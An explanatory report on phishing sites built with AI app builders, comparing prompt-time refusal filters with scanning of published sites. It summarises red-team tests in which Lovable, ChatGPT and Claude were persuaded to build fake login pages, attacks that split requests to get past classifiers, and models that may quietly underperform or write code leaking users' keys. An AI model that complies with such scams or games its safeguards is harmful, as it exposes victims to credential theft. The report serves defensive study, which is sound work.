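# Prompt-time refusal and post-deployment scanning in AI app builders

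## How an AI app builder turns a request into a live site, and where abuse can be stopped

An AI app builder is a tool in which an AI agent writes, previews and usually hosts a website or app from plain-language requests. Lovable, Replit and v0 (a product of the hosting company Vercel) are among the best known. Users can put a site online without writing code or renting a server, and trying a builder costs little. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, a 2025 article from an email-security company, describes a free Lovable plan with five prompts a day, each long enough to produce a full website, and free hosting.

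Those terms also suit criminals. In *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the security firm Aikido had found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service for AI projects. The pages impersonated Microsoft, PayPal and 26 other brands, and 29 of the 42 pages came from DeepSite, Hugging Face's own AI app builder.

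A provider can intervene at two points. Prompt-time refusal is any block while a site is being requested or generated, whether the model declines or a separate filter stops the job. Post-deployment scanning means inspecting sites that are already online, using software or people, and removing the harmful ones. Lovable told Proofpoint that it introduced both in July 2025. Neither can simply replace the other. In the Aikido count, flawless refusals in DeepSite could have prevented at most 29 of the 42 pages, while a scan of the host could have reached all of them. But refusal stops a page before any victim can open it.

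### Phishing in brief

Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords, card numbers or other personal data, typically on a website that imitates a brand they trust. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides a large attack into three phases: the attacker puts up the fake site, sends out messages with a link to it, and collects what the victims type. Before the first phase, the attacker needs a server and a page to put on it. Attackers have traditionally saved work by using a phishing kit, a package that installs a ready-made fake site. *PhishGen* (2026), which benchmarks model-written phishing pages against real kits, describes a newer method in which attackers generate pages from prompts instead of reusing templates. An AI app builder with hosting supplies both the page and the server.

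A phishing campaign is one run of messages that leads victims to a fake page. Oest and colleagues found that campaigns lasted an average of 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, based on data from October 2018 to September 2019 that they gathered with a large financial company. The data predates AI app builders, but it gives a rough sense of how long campaigns last.

Defenders have two main ways to cut a campaign short. In a takedown, the host or the registrar (the company that registered the domain name) removes the site, so nobody can reach it. A blocklist is a list of known harmful addresses that browsers and mail filters use to warn users or block access. The site stays online, and anyone whose software does not check the list can still reach it. Attackers counter both methods with cloaking, which shows a harmless page or an error message to visitors that look like security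 scanners and the fake login to everyone else. Oest and colleagues describe cloaking as the norm on modern phishing sites.

### One request, from prompt to visitors

Either a small employer or a fraudster might ask an AI app builder to "make a sign-in page for our staff benefits portal." Netcraft detects and takes down phishing sites, and its article *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* reports that criminals increasingly use these tools to clone human-resources software and benefits portals, which employees trust and the general public has never heard of.

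At this stage the provider can see the stated purpose, anything else the user has typed in the project, and the user's account. The account may reveal very little. Some of the platforms Netcraft examined required only an email address, and most accepted free webmail.

A site's malicious purpose may also never appear in a prompt. Lovable lets users "remix" public projects, which means copying someone else's site and changing it by chat. Proofpoint traced a fake UPS site from June 2025 to a remixable project named "ups-flow-harvester". Anyone could have copied it and asked only for new branding and a new destination for the stolen data.

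Next the agent writes code, which gives the provider more concrete evidence. The provider can inspect the logos, the form fields and where the form sends its contents. The UPS page collected card details and SMS codes and posted them to a Telegram channel, which no parcel company has reason to do. But the code on the builder's side can also be nearly empty. In a February 2025 campaign that Proofpoint describes, the Lovable page held only a maths puzzle of the kind that keeps bots out, and it redirected visitors who solved the puzzle to a counterfeit Microsoft login page hosted elsewhere.

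The user then previews the site, asks for changes and publishes it. Publishing on Lovable takes two clicks, and the company deploys a copy of the project to an address ending in lovable.app. According to Vercel's *Publish to a Domain*, v0 returns a live link about 30 seconds after the user presses the publish button.

A provider can run a publish-time check, which scans a site when it is created or published, before anyone sends visitors to it. The automatic checks in Lovable's publish dialog look for weaknesses in the app itself, such as mistakes in the database access rules, and their findings do not block publication by default. A fake login page without such weaknesses could pass with no warning. To detect deception, Lovable brought in the browser-security company Guardio. In the companies' joint announcement, Guardio describes scanning every site created on the platform for phishing,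 scams and impersonation, so that Lovable can remove malicious ones before visitors arrive.

Edits to a published site go live, at the same address, only when the user publishes again. A check that ran only on the first publication would therefore miss a bakery site that the user later edited to impersonate a bank and republished.

Paying users can put the site on a custom domain, a web address of their own. They can buy the domain from Lovable or connect one they bought elsewhere. Lovable knows the domain in both cases because it issues the certificate that secures the connection. The first custom domain normally becomes the site's primary address, and the lovable.app address redirects to it, so outsiders lose one clue that the site was built with Lovable. Luke Wood of Netcraft said that without the builder's subdomain, an AI-generated site "can look like any other website on the surface."

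Finally, once people visit the site, their traffic can give the provider evidence of abuse. The Replit page *Publish your app* lists what Replit's dashboards record for a published app, including requests, visitors, the sites that referred them, and their countries, browsers and devices. If the benefits portal of a forty-person firm drew thousands of visitors from a dozen countries in one morning, the provider would have grounds for suspicion that it could not get from the prompt or the code. But by then some of those visitors are already victims. Complaints come later still, because someone has to notice the fraud and find out where to report it.

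### A preview can already be online

The preview is often a private step before publication, as that account assumes. But it runs on the provider's servers at its own web address, and strangers can open that address if the settings allow it.

On Lovable, a user can create a shared preview link that anyone can open without an account. These links expire after seven days by default, though business customers can set them never to expire. Seven days is eight times as long as the average campaign that Oest and colleagues measured. If the user switches on public remixing, anyone with the project link can also preview the latest version, according to Lovable's page on project visibility. Lovable says the preview shares its backend (the database and server functions behind the page) with the published app. A working form on a shared preview can therefore store what a visitor types.

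Other builders restrict access to previews more tightly. Replit's *Development URLs* describes preview addresses as private by default, though users can turn the protection off. An earlier version of the page described previews as open to anyone with the address. Replit's previews also run only while the user is working on the app, and their addresses can change between sessions, so they are poorly suited to mass mailings. v0 gives each preview its own address, according to Vercel's *Deployments*. Vercel's *Set team-wide defaults for Deployment Protection* states that new projects start with protected previews, but a team can choose "None" instead, and Vercel also offers shareable links that bypass the protection.

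Proofpoint describes no campaign that depended on a preview link, so this route for abuse is possible but not established. Even so, a site must count as deployed once an outsider can open it, even if the user has not published it, so a scanner that covers only published projects starts too late.

### What the provider loses when the code leaves

Users can also export their code. Lovable lets users on every plan sync their code to an outside repository, and paying users can download it as a zip file. Another company can then host the live site, even while the user keeps editing it in Lovable. Businesses have good reason to want a tool they can leave, but outside hosting changes what the builder can observe.

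| Step | What the builder can observe when it hosts the site | After export to another host |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Stated purpose, earlier requests, account details | The same, for as long as the user builds there |
| Code | Logos, form fields, where the form sends data | The version that the agent wrote; later outside edits may be invisible |
| Preview | The working page | The same, while the user still previews there |
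| Publication | The exact version that visitors get | Lost |
| Domain name | The builder's subdomain or the custom domain | Lost |
| Visitors | Volume, referring sites, countries | Lost, apart from calls to a backend left with the builder |
| Complaints | Reports from victims, brands and researchers | Mostly go to the new host |

Once a site is exported, the builder can no longer see it or take it down, and any further scanning is up to the new host. Prompt-time refusal is then close to the only control the builder has left, which is the best structural argument in its favour. The exception is when the visible site moves but Lovable's built-in backend stays in place. If the stolen passwords still flow into a database that Lovable runs, the company can inspect that database and switch it off.

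### The people behind the controls

Some cases need human judgment. A company's trust-and-safety team enforces its rules on users by investigating reports, removing content, closing accounts and hearing appeals. Lovable's *Platform Rules* forbid fake login pages, along with one-to-one copies of known sites that use the real names and logos, but they allow educational material and fiction that the user clearly labels. Somebody has to decide whether these rules allow a security-training exercise.

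Much of a trust-and-safety team's work begins with cases that automated systems can't settle. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, built a phishing-detection system that passes inconclusive results to its trust-and-safety investigators. Other cases come from outside reports. Lovable's *Phishing/Fraud Report* promises action within 24 hours on confirmed violations and prioritizes active phishing. The team must also reverse its own wrong decisions. Lovable's *Project Blocked/Taken Down* tells users how to appeal and says the company will restore legitimate projects it wrongly flagged. At GitLab, which hosts software code, the team also handles copyright notices, according to *Trust & Safety Team*.

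### How to count mistakes

Both controls sort cases into harmful and legitimate, and both get some wrong. Four quantities describe how well they do.

- The base rate, *b*, is the share of all cases that are harmful.
- Recall, *r*, is the share of harmful cases that the control catches.
- The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly flags. Each such case is a false positive.
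- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful.

Precision follows from the other three. Harmful cases that the control catches make up *b·r* of the total. Legitimate cases that it flags by mistake make up (1−*b*)·*f*. Divide the first by the sum of the two:

**precision = b·r / (b·r + (1−b)·f)**

When the base rate of abuse, *b*, is tiny, even a small *f* can produce more false alarms than catches. Harmful cases outnumber legitimate ones among those flagged only if *r/f* is greater than (1−*b*)/*b*, so the control has to be better at telling the two apart when abuse is rarer.

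Error rates for these controls are also measured in different units, because a prompt filter classifies requests, a scanner classifies sites, and an account ban applies to a user. One honest user may send hundreds of requests to build a single site, so the same false positive rate has different effects for a filter and a scanner. A company can estimate precision by reviewing what it flagged, but to measure recall it would also have to count the phishing pages it missed.

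The comparison between refusal and scanning depends on four tests. The first is how many legitimate users each control blocks, and how much that harms them. The second is whether the control still catches the finished product when someone splits a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. The third is delay, because a campaign may last less than a day and a correct verdict does little good after the victims have visited the site. The fourth is how each control performed when companies used it against real criminals, who read the error messages and try again.

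## How harmful requests are refused during generation

Either the model or the software around it can refuse a request. The model's developer has trained it to decline some requests. One filter may scan the prompt before it reaches the model, and another may scan the output as the model generates it. The app builder may also check the whole project against its own rules.

Different companies may run these controls. An app builder that uses another company's model gets the refusals trained into it, and sometimes the maker's filters too. For example, Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* mentions trust-and-safety filters that ship with the Anthropic models Google hosts. Google notes that such filters block harmful output but don't directly change how the model behaves.

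### Refusal trained into the model

Developers train a chat model on examples until it tends to decline certain requests. Its input is everything in the conversation: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, and any files or screenshots. The model may refuse, produce a limited version of what the user asked for, or comply fully. No separate part of the model decides whether to refuse, so any change to the input can change the response.

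Trained refusal works best when users state a harmful purpose. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes asking six chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. Five mostly refused when the request was clearly for fraud. The sixth, Grok, wrote the email with a warning not to use it in the real world. Reuters still judged the refusal training "often ineffective".

The model can't check who the user is or whether a stated reason is true. A user asking for a website may not even need to give a reason. If an employer and a fraudster both ask for a staff benefits portal, a model with no other information must either refuse both requests or fulfill both.

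### Filters on the prompt

A prompt filter is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads the user's message and returns a score or a category. The operator decides how to act on the result. Cloudflare sells a ready-made filter, and its *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* explains that customers can apply it to prompts, responses or both, and can either block what it catches or only flag it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a milder option than blocking. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the model's reply.

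Caffeine, another AI app builder, describes its filter in unusual detail. Classifiers from outside suppliers check every message for harmful content and for attempts to override the model's instructions. When they block a message, no build runs and the user pays nothing. Caffeine also deletes the message from the model's conversation history, so the user can rephrase and try again immediately.

When a user rewords a refused request, the model sees only the reworded version. This helps honest users who chose an unlucky phrase, but it also hides a fraudster's real purpose if they stated it only in the first request. Caffeine reserves action against accounts for "clear, repeated policy violations", so it presumably keeps a record of them, but the model can't use it.

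Caffeine says that its classifiers evaluate patterns in text, not intent. A prompt filter therefore misses harmful requests phrased in ordinary language, and can miss a request that the user has scattered in pieces across a long, otherwise harmless text.

### Filters on the output

An output filter checks a model's output as it is generated and can stop it partway through. In an AI app builder the output is code, so a filter could detect a bank's logo above a form that sends passwords to a third party, even if the user's request sounded innocent. A filter that checks only the output may miss harmful content that looks harmless on its own, such as an answer the user asked the model to write in an agreed cipher.

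*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of filters, one on the prompt and one on the output. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. Later testers got past both filters by splitting their requests into pieces or disguising the answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the prompt that led to it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old pair of classifiers over 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. That is about half the old rate, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up about four weaknesses. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run.

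To cut the cost, the researchers put a cheap filter in front of a stronger one. As a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The cheap filter is a linear probe, which multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

**p = σ(w·ψ + c)**

Here ψ stands for the activations, *w* for the weights, *c* for a constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A running average smooths the scores so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

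If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second filter, a classifier the researchers trained from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some computing time, and the user never notices.

The team ran this system for a month from December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment where the filters scored messages without blocking them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* system had refused 0.38%. The new system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier, and testers who spent about 1,700 hours attacking it found one serious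 weakness.

An app builder can't assume those figures would apply to its own filter. Anthropic made the system to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and very few honest customers need a detailed recipe for one. A phishing filter would have to separate fake login pages from the real ones that many honest customers need. Those cases look much more alike, so the filter could easily refuse more legitimate requests, miss more harmful ones, or both. The 0.05% is also a refusal rate that includes any harmful requests the system caught, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05% and the precision is unknown.

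A builder that rents a model over the internet usually can't use a probe either, because a probe needs the model's activations and the builder receives only text. It could still put a small text classifier in front of a larger one. An earlier version from the same team worked this way. It sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier and used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

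### The builder's own check on the project

The builder is the only party that knows what its product is for and what its customers have agreed to, so it can write rules that would make no sense for a general chatbot. Lovable, for example, bans one-to-one copies of known sites with real names and logos. The ban applies regardless of motive, so it covers a student who clones a bank's login page for practice as well as a thief.

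Andriushchenko (2025), who works at Lovable, described the company's check in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* in August of that year. Lovable evaluates every piece of content against more than a dozen of its own policies, as well as standard AI safety guidelines. It keeps content flagged as malware, phishing or impersonation off the platform. Andriushchenko reported that the system blocked about 1,000 separate projects a day and that staff had also taken down more than 300 sites over the previous two weeks.

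At that pace, the automatic check stopped about 14,000 projects in the two weeks when staff removed 300 sites. These numbers don't show the check's recall or precision, because the 300 are only the sites that staff found, and Lovable didn't report how many of the blocked projects were harmless. An undated Lovable security page, *SOC 2 Type II Audited & ISO 27001:2022 Certified*, gives a figure of 10,000 malicious prompts prevented daily. The higher figure may reflect more abuse, a stricter filter or just a different unit, since one user can send dozens of prompts for a single project.

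A rule about names and logos also doesn't cover a login page with no branding, or the bare maths puzzle that led visitors to a fake Microsoft page on another host. And a reviewer, human or automated, may not recognise the payroll portal of a little-known company.

Caffeine also screens domain names for brand impersonation before users can register them through the platform. This check doesn't require judging the page itself.

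### Why a builder may comply where a chat assistant refuses

Two products that run on similar models can respond differently to the same fraudster, partly because their system prompts differ. A chat assistant's system prompt describes a general helper, while an app builder's describes a developer whose job is to deliver an app. System prompts can also make refusal more likely. Malloy and Tegawende (2026) tested coding agents in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* and suspected that hidden instructions from the services they used were partly responsible for the refusals they saw. Outsiders usually can't see these instructions, so it is hard to say how much they matter.

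The evidence on how the task itself affects refusal is stronger. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) kept the models, prompts, interface and settings the same and changed only how the harmful request reached the model. The models refused in direct chat and mostly refused when the request sat in a data file or took the form of a single code edit, so a code editor alone was not enough to weaken refusal. They produced the harmful material when the request was part of a longer stretch of ordinary engineering, with files to read, scripts to run and a result to improve.

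*Breaking the Code* (2025) tests how models respond to requests for malicious software, both on their own and inside a coding agent. The agent raised the success rate of attacks by a factor of about 1.6 on average, and more than doubled it for some models. This was partly because the agent software automatically prompted the model to continue after a refusal, and on the next step the model's own reasoning often led it to comply.

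GPT-4.1 was the only model that did better inside the agent, but the result makes it look better than it was. It agreed to help in about 35% of cases and then often responded with a clarifying question, which a real criminal would have answered but the automated test couldn't.

The last reason is that people who use a builder describe features and rarely explain why they want them, so their requests usually lack words that signal harmful intent. *Breaking the Code* found that agents complied more often with requests without such words than with explicit ones, across all three agent frameworks it tested.

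Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (April 2025) is the best-known direct comparison of an app builder with chat assistants. Researchers opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and the builder Lovable, and posed as a novice who wanted to steal Microsoft passwords by text message. They followed a scripted decision tree, moving on to the next part of the scam if the AI complied and trying prepared ways of persuading it if it refused. After the opening stage, they asked for improvements in five areas: the page's likeness to the real one, evasion of scanners, hosting, collection of the passwords, and the text messages.

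An AI could collect up to 380 points for helping. Guardio converted the points to a scale on which 10 means highly resistant and 0 means fully helpful to the scammer. A news report stored by the AI Incident Database gives the results:

- ChatGPT: 8.0
- Claude: 4.3
- Lovable: 1.8

ChatGPT and Claude refused the first request but complied after the first scripted attempt to persuade them, and each earned 25 of 50 points. Lovable complied immediately and earned all 50. Within moments it had put a convincing Microsoft login page online, at an address that misspelled "Microsoft". It then declined to help send the messages or store the passwords. Later in the test it built the password storage anyway, along with an unrequested dashboard for browsing the stolen data.

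These scores combine how often a tool refuses with how capable it is, which a provider would want to measure separately. Lovable got 19 of 20 points for hosting because it sells hosting, while ChatGPT got 4 for suggesting places to host a page. A builder that refused more often than a chatbot could still score worse if the pages it did make were better. Guardio sells protection against such scams and later became Lovable's supplier.

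Guardio ran the test about three months before Lovable introduced its prompt-time and post-deployment controls in July 2025, so Lovable's score of 1.8 predates them. Guardio called the benchmark version 1.0 and planned to add more platforms, but it does not appear to have run a second round.

### Willing models and working pages

A refusal rate measures only how often a model refuses requests. The risk to potential victims also depends on whether the pages the model does make can steal anything.

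Malloy and Tegawende tested about 40 models as coding agents in a standard programming editor. Each got five prompts, a picture of the site to copy and a false but respectable reason for the request. A model succeeded if the resulting code ran without errors and showed a page on the researchers' own computer. Sixteen of the 37 models in the results table never managed it. Only two of those, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, were refusing. The other 14 were mostly just bad at operating the editor. (The paper's methods section says that no model refused, which contradicts its results. The logs support the refusals, since Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about 500 tokens, where most models used hundreds of thousands.)

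The older Claude Opus 4 had produced a running page all five times. A builder that switched from it to the newer model could therefore have seen refusals jump without changing anything else. But the test provides little evidence about theft, because the researchers didn't check whether the pages could collect a password.

*PhishGen* tested whether 14 models would produce working phishing pages. Some of the models were "uncensored", meaning open models without their makers' restrictions. The researchers asked for login pages that imitated Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, along with server code to save whatever a visitor typed. They reworded many of the prompts to get past safeguards. Software then opened each page, submitted made-up credentials and checked for a file on the server that contained them.

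The models answered 96.8% of 30,192 prompts, and 96.2% of the answers rendered as proper pages. Only 38.7% of those pages collected and saved credentials. Together, these rates mean that 36% of the prompts led to a working phishing page. The figures below, calculated from the counts for seven of the models, show how widely the results varied. They exclude prompts containing the word "phishing", which only the uncensored models received.

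| Model | Prompts answered | Rendered pages that worked | Prompts that led to a working page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 79% | 78% |
| Gemini | 99% | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT 5 | 81% | 34% | 27% |
| Dolphin (uncensored) | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Phi | 91% | 4% | 3% |

GPT 4.1 was the most dangerous model in the study, even though it refused about one prompt in twenty. Dolphin never refused but was nearly useless, so ranking the models by refusals alone would have wrongly rated it more dangerous than GPT 4.1.

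GPT 5 was unusual in that it answered four prompts in five, but barely a quarter of the prompts led to a working page. Its pages were mostly generic login forms without the brand's name, and in 347 cases the server code redirected the visitor without saving anything. The model may have been refusing without saying so, by responding but leaving out the harmful part. *PhishGen* does not draw that conclusion, and the data can't confirm it or rule it out. Malloy and Tegawende raise the same possibility about poor-quality pages in their own test.

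Refusals also depended on the target brand. GPT 5 answered 88% of prompts about Facebook and 76% of those about Wells Fargo, so a fraudster who was refused for one brand could try another.

A working page may still look too unlike the real one to fool anyone. In a separate part of the study, 61 participants compared generated pages with the real ones and rated their similarity at 2.02 out of 5 on average. GPT 4.1's pages scored highest, at 3.05. The researchers also examined 64 phishing kits that criminals had used and found that 58% worked. Pages generated by GPT 4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini worked more often than that.

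The 38.7% is probably too low for AI app builders. The most common failure (7,061 of 17,232) was a form that seemed to submit correctly while the server saved nothing. *PhishGen* tested models alone, and nobody debugged their code afterwards. A builder supplies a working database and an agent that can fix its own mistakes, and both would help with this kind of failure. But *PhishGen* also didn't include the filters and project checks that a builder can add, so the 96.8% is not an estimate of how often a builder would comply.

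### Honest requests that produce harmful code

All the controls so far are designed for cases where somebody wants to do harm, but harmful code can also come from a request with no bad intent for a filter to detect. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a legitimate trading platform. The platform had no official interface for such scripts, and ChatGPT wrote code that used a fake one. The code sent the user's private wallet key to a scammer's address, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it.

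In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models include malicious web addresses in code written for ordinary requests. They began with two public lists of scam sites, found 28,570 pages that were still readable, and had three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout) write ordinary programming requests related to each page's subject. The same three models and a fourth, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote the code. The researchers counted a program as malicious if any of three detection services flagged an address in it. On average, 4.24% of the programs met this criterion.

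That rate doesn't apply to everyday coding, because the requests came from topics that scammers already exploit. The researchers also tested seven newer models on 1,377 of the requests that had led all four original models to produce malicious code. The newer models produced malicious code for between 12.9% and 47.3% of these requests. The rates are high because this was a deliberate stress test, but they show that the newer models had the same problem.

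Refusal reduced malicious code only by blocking many requests that looked ordinary. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced malicious code for the smallest share of requests, 12.9%, but its filter blocked 40% of all requests. Among the requests each model completed, Gemini's code was malicious 22% of the time and GPT-5's 25%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

General-purpose filters did worse. One from Nvidia blocked none of the prompts and caught at most 0.7% of the malicious code. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs. Llama Guard 3, from the family of filters that Cloudflare's product uses, flagged 8%. These filters screen for harmful subject matter, which a payment script with one wrong address doesn't contain.

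When Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o web search and told it to check the safety of every address it used, its rate of malicious code fell from 50% to 29%. As a simpler remedy, they recommend extracting the addresses from the finished code and looking them up in a database of known scams before the user gets the code. They knew of no widely used model that did this.

An AI app builder could run the same lookup on every project. It would catch a known malicious address whether the user is honest or a thief sending passwords there, but it would miss addresses that nobody has reported. The models in the study produced 62 scam domains that were missing from the researchers' lists. MetaMask, which maintains one of the lists, later confirmed and added them.

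## How published sites are scanned and removed

Suppose a fraudster has got past every filter and published a fake PayPal login page on an AI app builder, and no one has visited it yet. To remove the page, the provider has to select it for inspection, load it, collect evidence, decide whether it is fraudulent and take it down. A mistake or delay at any step can leave the page online.

### How a site reaches the scanner

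The earliest chance to scan a site is when it is published. The app builder knows the new address as soon as it creates it, while an outside security company usually has to wait until the address appears in an email or a complaint. The builder can keep the site offline until the scan finishes, or let it go live and scan it immediately afterwards. Scanning afterwards spares honest users a wait, but anyone can briefly visit the page before it has been checked.

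A periodic rescan checks sites that are already online. Lovable told Proofpoint that it automatically scans published projects every day, according to TechRadar's *Top AI website builder Lovable hit in worrying cyberattack*. With daily scans, a site that turns harmful can go almost 24 hours before its next scan, or 12 hours on average if the change comes at a random time.

The number of sites is not much of an obstacle to scanning. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes an analysis by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field, which found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from December 2025 to September 2026. The true number is probably higher because the archive covers only part of the web, but a scanner could load 159,041 sites once a day at fewer than two a second.

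The last route is a complaint. Lovable asks people to email it the suspect site's URL, a description and any evidence, such as screenshots, and asks brand owners for proof that they own the brand. Replit accepts reports through a button or by email, and its staff review them. Complaints come late, but they can contain evidence that no scanner has. For example, if a site shows scanners a harmless page, a victim's screenshot may be the provider's only view of the page that victims see.

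| When the scan runs | Longest wait | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At publication | None with a gate, otherwise brief | A chance to act before the first visitor | Anything that changes afterwards |
| Daily | Almost 24 hours | Later changes to the site | Harm done between scans |
| On complaint | No limit | The page as a victim saw it | Fraud that nobody reports |

### Lovable's arrangement with Guardio

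Lovable checks for deceptive sites with the same detection engine that Guardio uses in its browser-security product. Guardio lists fake logins, scams, and bridge pages, which exist to hide something illicit further on, among its targets.

It isn't clear whether Guardio's engine scans sites before or after they go live. CTech's *Vibe coding unicorn Lovable and Israel's Guardio partner* says the engine blocks phishing sites "before they go live". The companies are more cautious in their own announcement, promising removal before visitors reach the site, and Igor Andriushchenko, Lovable's head of security, says Guardio scans every site "as it's published". That wording fits scanning after publication at least as well as scanning before it.

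Guardio advertises verdicts in 10 to 30 milliseconds on its sales page, which would be fast enough to check a site before letting it through without users noticing a delay. However, that is almost certainly too little time to open an unfamiliar site in a browser and wait for it to load.

The difference may not matter much for phishing by email, since the fraudster still has to send the messages after publishing. It matters more whether the engine checks an edited site again when its owner republishes it. The announcement mentions "newly created sites", which doesn't make clear whether this happens.

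Guardio, which sells this service, publicly criticised Lovable before Lovable became a customer. Lovable scored worst of the three products in Guardio's VibeScamming test. In August 2025, Guardio's *Scamlexity* described how researchers used a single prompt to get Lovable to build a fake Walmart shop for testing AI browsers. They joked that Lovable's staff still hadn't read the earlier report. Lovable had introduced its new controls a month before *Scamlexity* was published, but the researchers may have built the shop before those controls existed.

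None of this makes the criticism wrong, and Guardio is a sensible choice of supplier because it has studied how to abuse Lovable. But Guardio now has a commercial reason to present the engine as a success, and Lovable has one to present its platform as safe. In their announcement, the companies credit the arrangement with preventing millions of harmful visits, but they don't explain how they calculated that figure or give the engine's recall or false positive rate.

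### From an address to a verdict

The scanner first opens the site in an automated browser, because many modern sites send a nearly empty file and build the page with JavaScript in the visitor's browser. Rendering the page gives the scanner the finished text and layout, a screenshot, and a record of every other server the page contacts.

The scanner then extracts signals, and brand marks are an obvious first choice. Phishpedia, an academic detector, looks for known logos in a screenshot. *PhishGen* ran it on pages generated by its 14 models, and Phishpedia flagged only 15.5% of those that rendered properly, compared with 53.1% of criminals' own phishing kits. Kits usually include a copy of the real logo, while models redraw it in code, mostly without success. The brand's name appeared on 84.4% of the generated pages, but a recognisable logo appeared on only 18.2%.

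Phishpedia's detection rate varied widely between models. By the study's counts, it flagged 67% of the pages from GPT 4.1, whose imitations people rated as the most lifelike, so some of the pages Phishpedia missed were poor fakes. Llama 4 is more worrying, because 79% of its pages could steal a password and Phishpedia flagged only 20% of all its pages. Giving the model a screenshot of the real site produces a better imitation that is also easier to detect. Phishpedia flagged 26% to 31% of the pages made with a screenshot and at most 15% of the others.

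*PhishGen* therefore recommends giving more weight to the brand's name, especially next to a login or payment form. On its own, this rule would flag many honest shops, since a "Pay with PayPal" button puts a brand name beside a payment form. Checking where the data goes is a better way to tell these shops from phishing pages, because an honest shop sends the customer to PayPal to log in, while a fake page sends the password to someone else.

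Three more signals help:

- The domain name may contain a brand or a misspelling of one.
- The code may closely match a page that the provider has already removed.
- The account may have a history of blocked prompts or suspended sites.

No single signal settles most cases, so the scanner has to combine them into a score. One simple method starts with the odds that any site is phishing and multiplies them for each signal it finds:

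**new odds = old odds × (share of phishing sites with the signal ÷ share of honest sites with it)**

Suppose that one published site in 1,000 is phishing, so the odds of phishing are 1 to 999. Suppose also that 84.4% of phishing sites name the brand they imitate, as in *PhishGen*, and that 1% of honest sites mention the same brand. If the scanner finds the name, the odds rise 84-fold, but the chance of phishing is still only about 8%. Suppose further that half of phishing sites and one in 200 honest sites send passwords to an unrelated server. If the scanner finds that too, the odds rise another 100-fold and the chance reaches 89%.

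All of these figures except the 84.4% are invented. The method also assumes that the signals are independent, but real ones overlap, so its estimates tend to be overconfident.

The provider then chooses two thresholds. Software removes sites that score above the upper threshold and leaves up those below the lower one, and a person reviews the rest. If the provider removed every site at 89%, roughly one in nine of the removed sites would belong to an honest user.

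Clear rules make the reviewer's job easier. Lovable bans one-to-one copies, so a reviewer only has to judge how close the copy is, not why somebody made it.

### How Cloudflare automated its reviews

Cloudflare has described such a system in more detail than most large hosts have. Until 2024, its investigators read each phishing report, looked at the site and decided what to do. Cloudflare (2025) explains how it automated that work.

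Each reported address goes to a scanner, which returns the rendered page, its network requests and other attributes of the site. Cloudflare's machine-learning classifiers examine the page and its files, while the system checks technical clues from the scan against lists of known threats and against services that categorize domains. A set of rules then combines the results and proposes a verdict and an action. Inconclusive cases go to investigators, along with the system's analysis.

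The engineers based the rules on how investigators had handled similar reports and on patterns of abuse they had noticed. This is a practical way to make consistent decisions quickly, but it can repeat past mistakes. The rules also account for people who report legitimate sites, either by accident or to get them taken down.

In the first half of 2024, Cloudflare resolved 37% of phishing reports automatically and took a median of 3.4 days to act on reports about sites it hosted. In the second half, with the new system, it resolved 78% automatically and the median fell to under an hour.

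That is a real improvement, but the median makes it look more complete than it was. When software handles well over half of the reports, the median report is probably one of those, and the slow cases don't affect the figure. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H2 2025* gives some idea of how long slow cases take. Software resolved 89% of phishing reports in that half-year, with a median of less than an hour. For reports about hosted content that software did not resolve, the median was 154 hours (over six days). This second figure covers every kind of abuse, including copyright claims, and includes the time customers get to respond to a notice, so it probably overstates the wait for phishing.

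The automated share fell to 62% in the first half of 2025, from the 78% Cloudflare reported for the previous half-year. The mix of reports or the method of counting them may have changed.

In the second half of 2025, Cloudflare acted against phishing in hosted content more often on its own initiative than in response to reports.

### What a host can read and a crawler can't

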